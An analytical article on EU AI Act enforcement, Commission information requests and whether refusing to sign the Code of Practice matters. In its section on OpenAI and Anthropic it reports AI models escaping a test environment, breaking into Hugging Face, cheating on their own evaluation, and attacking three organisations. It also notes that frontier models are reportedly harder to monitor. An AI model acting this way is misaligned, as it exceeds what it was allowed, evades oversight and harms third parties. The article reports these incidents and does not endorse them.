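Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the Commission's questions to Euractiv that week. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models, including the physical infrastructure, against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

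The other questions were about copyright and went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had reported that many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none.

A Commission spokesman said the recipients of the information requests were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission has not published a list of them. When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, none replied immediately.

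By Virkkunen's account, the Commission chose companies for what they had failed to do, not for refusing to sign. A signatory could therefore receive a request if it had not published a training summary, and a non-signatory might not receive one if it had published a summary and answered the Commission's letters.

The Commission treats companies that have not signed the Code as bound by the Act. It sent requests to more than 30 companies, but only 22, counting xAI, were listed on 9 September as having signed any part of the Code. At least nine of the recipients had therefore signed nothing, and the Commission was still demanding that they account for duties they would not have if refusing to sign exempted them from the Act.

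### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the models had escaped from a secure test environment and were trying to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

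Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission made its demand no later than 9 October, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX.

Uuk described further questions in a newsletter of 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether Uuk was describing a second round of requests or giving a fuller account of the October requests.

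On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over them. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The defence concerns the scope of the Act, so a non-signatory in the same position could use it too.

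### Have non-signatories had more scrutiny?

The Commission had warned that companies outside the Code might receive more requests. Nothing public yet shows whether they have.

Signing the Code may indirectly reduce a provider's chance of receiving a formal request. The August requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, according to an Agence Europe report cited by Cornelißen. Virkkunen likewise told Euractiv that some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Signatories can meet the Office through their taskforce, though non-signatories can also talk to it.

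OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies named, are both full signatories. This doesn't show that signatories get more scrutiny, because both companies attracted attention through widely reported break-ins, and the press is more likely to find out about a request to a famous company than to an obscure one.

Borak wrote that the August requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The later questions that became public went only to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed the code. Meta had refused to sign, so it would be an obvious target if refusing strongly attracted scrutiny. But the Meta incident may have been less serious, or the Commission may have questioned Meta without anyone reporting it.

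Only the Commission has the information needed to settle the matter: how many signatories and non-signatories received requests, how many providers are in each group, and how demanding the questions were.

### Meta in 2026

The first model in Meta's new Muse family, Muse Spark, came out in April without open weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, saying it had not decided whether to publish the weights but still planned to publish those of version 1.2. Muse Wonder followed on 12 October. Meta said the model matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, and again left open whether it would publish the weights.

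Publishing a model's weights can reduce Meta's obligations under the Act only if the model does not carry systemic risk, in which case the open-source exemption could spare Meta some of the paperwork. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, wrote that the decision on weights determines what the Act requires of Meta. But Muse Wonder probably does carry systemic risk if it is as capable as Meta says, and then publishing its weights would not change Meta's obligations. The choice matters for Meta's smaller models, and Meta has already released the weights of one with 30 billion parameters.

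Meta is also preparing to bring its Muse agent to the EU. It launched the assistant in North America in September, and Muse Wonder is to power the paid version. On 30 November the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the coming release, according to the Cyprus News Agency report *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026). According to the same report, the Commission was ready to accept commitments from Meta, but those concern the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms.

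Once the agent is on the EU market, Meta will be subject to the Act's duties for the model behind it, if it is not already. The transition period won't apply, because the Muse models are all newer than August 2025.

#### The other code that Meta signed

In July 2026 Meta announced that it would sign the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, an EU code under the AI Act that deals with marking and labelling images, video and other material made with AI. This is a different code from the one Meta had refused to sign, and Meta had not changed its mind about that one. Markus Reinisch, Meta's vice-president of public policy for Europe, confirmed the decision in a company statement, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026). Nearly 200 organisations signed, including Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join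 nearly 200 organizations* (2026).

The names are easy to confuse because the General-Purpose AI Code also has a chapter on transparency. But the labelling code covers separate duties under Article 50 and has its own signatories. Signing it does not show that Meta meets Articles 53 to 55.

It does show that Meta has no objection in principle to EU codes of practice. The labelling code also works like the one Meta refused. As PPC Land pointed out, signing is voluntary, but the Article 50 duties have applied to companies since 2 August 2026 whether or not they sign.

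#### How Meta shows that it complies

Outsiders can check very little of this, because the Act requires Meta to publish a training summary but not a gap analysis or its technical documentation.

The Commission does not appear to have announced whether it considers Meta's measures adequate. There is therefore no support for claiming either that Meta is ignoring the Act or that the Commission has accepted its approach.

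### Does weak enforcement make refusal safe?

Someone might still think that the Commission is too small to catch anyone, so refusing to sign is safe in practice.

The AI Office has few people to examine the most advanced models of companies around the world. In June 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people, though the two figures may count slightly different things.

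The Office also depends heavily on what providers tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build up the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results.

The AI Office has some outside help. The European Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. The Commission can appoint panel members or other specialists to evaluate a model on its behalf. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic in September, according to Cornelißen. The AI Office can also learn of problems through the channels it has opened for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers'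 models.

The absence of fines so far shows little, because the European Commission has had its powers for only four months. Under its procedural rules, it can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information or for access to a model, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, which court proceedings can extend.

Suppose a provider releases a model in September 2026 without a training summary and publishes one in March 2028. This would presumably count as continuing conduct, so the Commission would have until March 2033 to fine it. If the Commission sent a request about the missing summary in March 2030, the deadline would move to March 2035. Further requests could move it again, but not beyond March 2038 unless there was a court case. A company relying on the AI Office being small in 2026 would therefore also need it to stay weak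 for years.

These rules for model providers are final. In October 2026 the Commission published a separate draft with similar time limits for certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). That draft would probably cover the Muse agent, while the July regulation covers the model behind it.

A small enforcement staff could still favour non-signatories. Assessing a company's own measures should take longer than checking a signatory against a known set, so a thin gap analysis might go unread for a long time. But the company would not know whether its measures were adequate, and it could still be fined for them years later.

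The argument from weak enforcement is mostly about the Act, not the Code. If the Commission rarely catches companies that break the Act, a signatory that breaks it benefits as much as a non-signatory that does the same. A non-signatory that meets its duties in its own way doesn't depend on weak enforcement, because refusing to sign has never been an offence.
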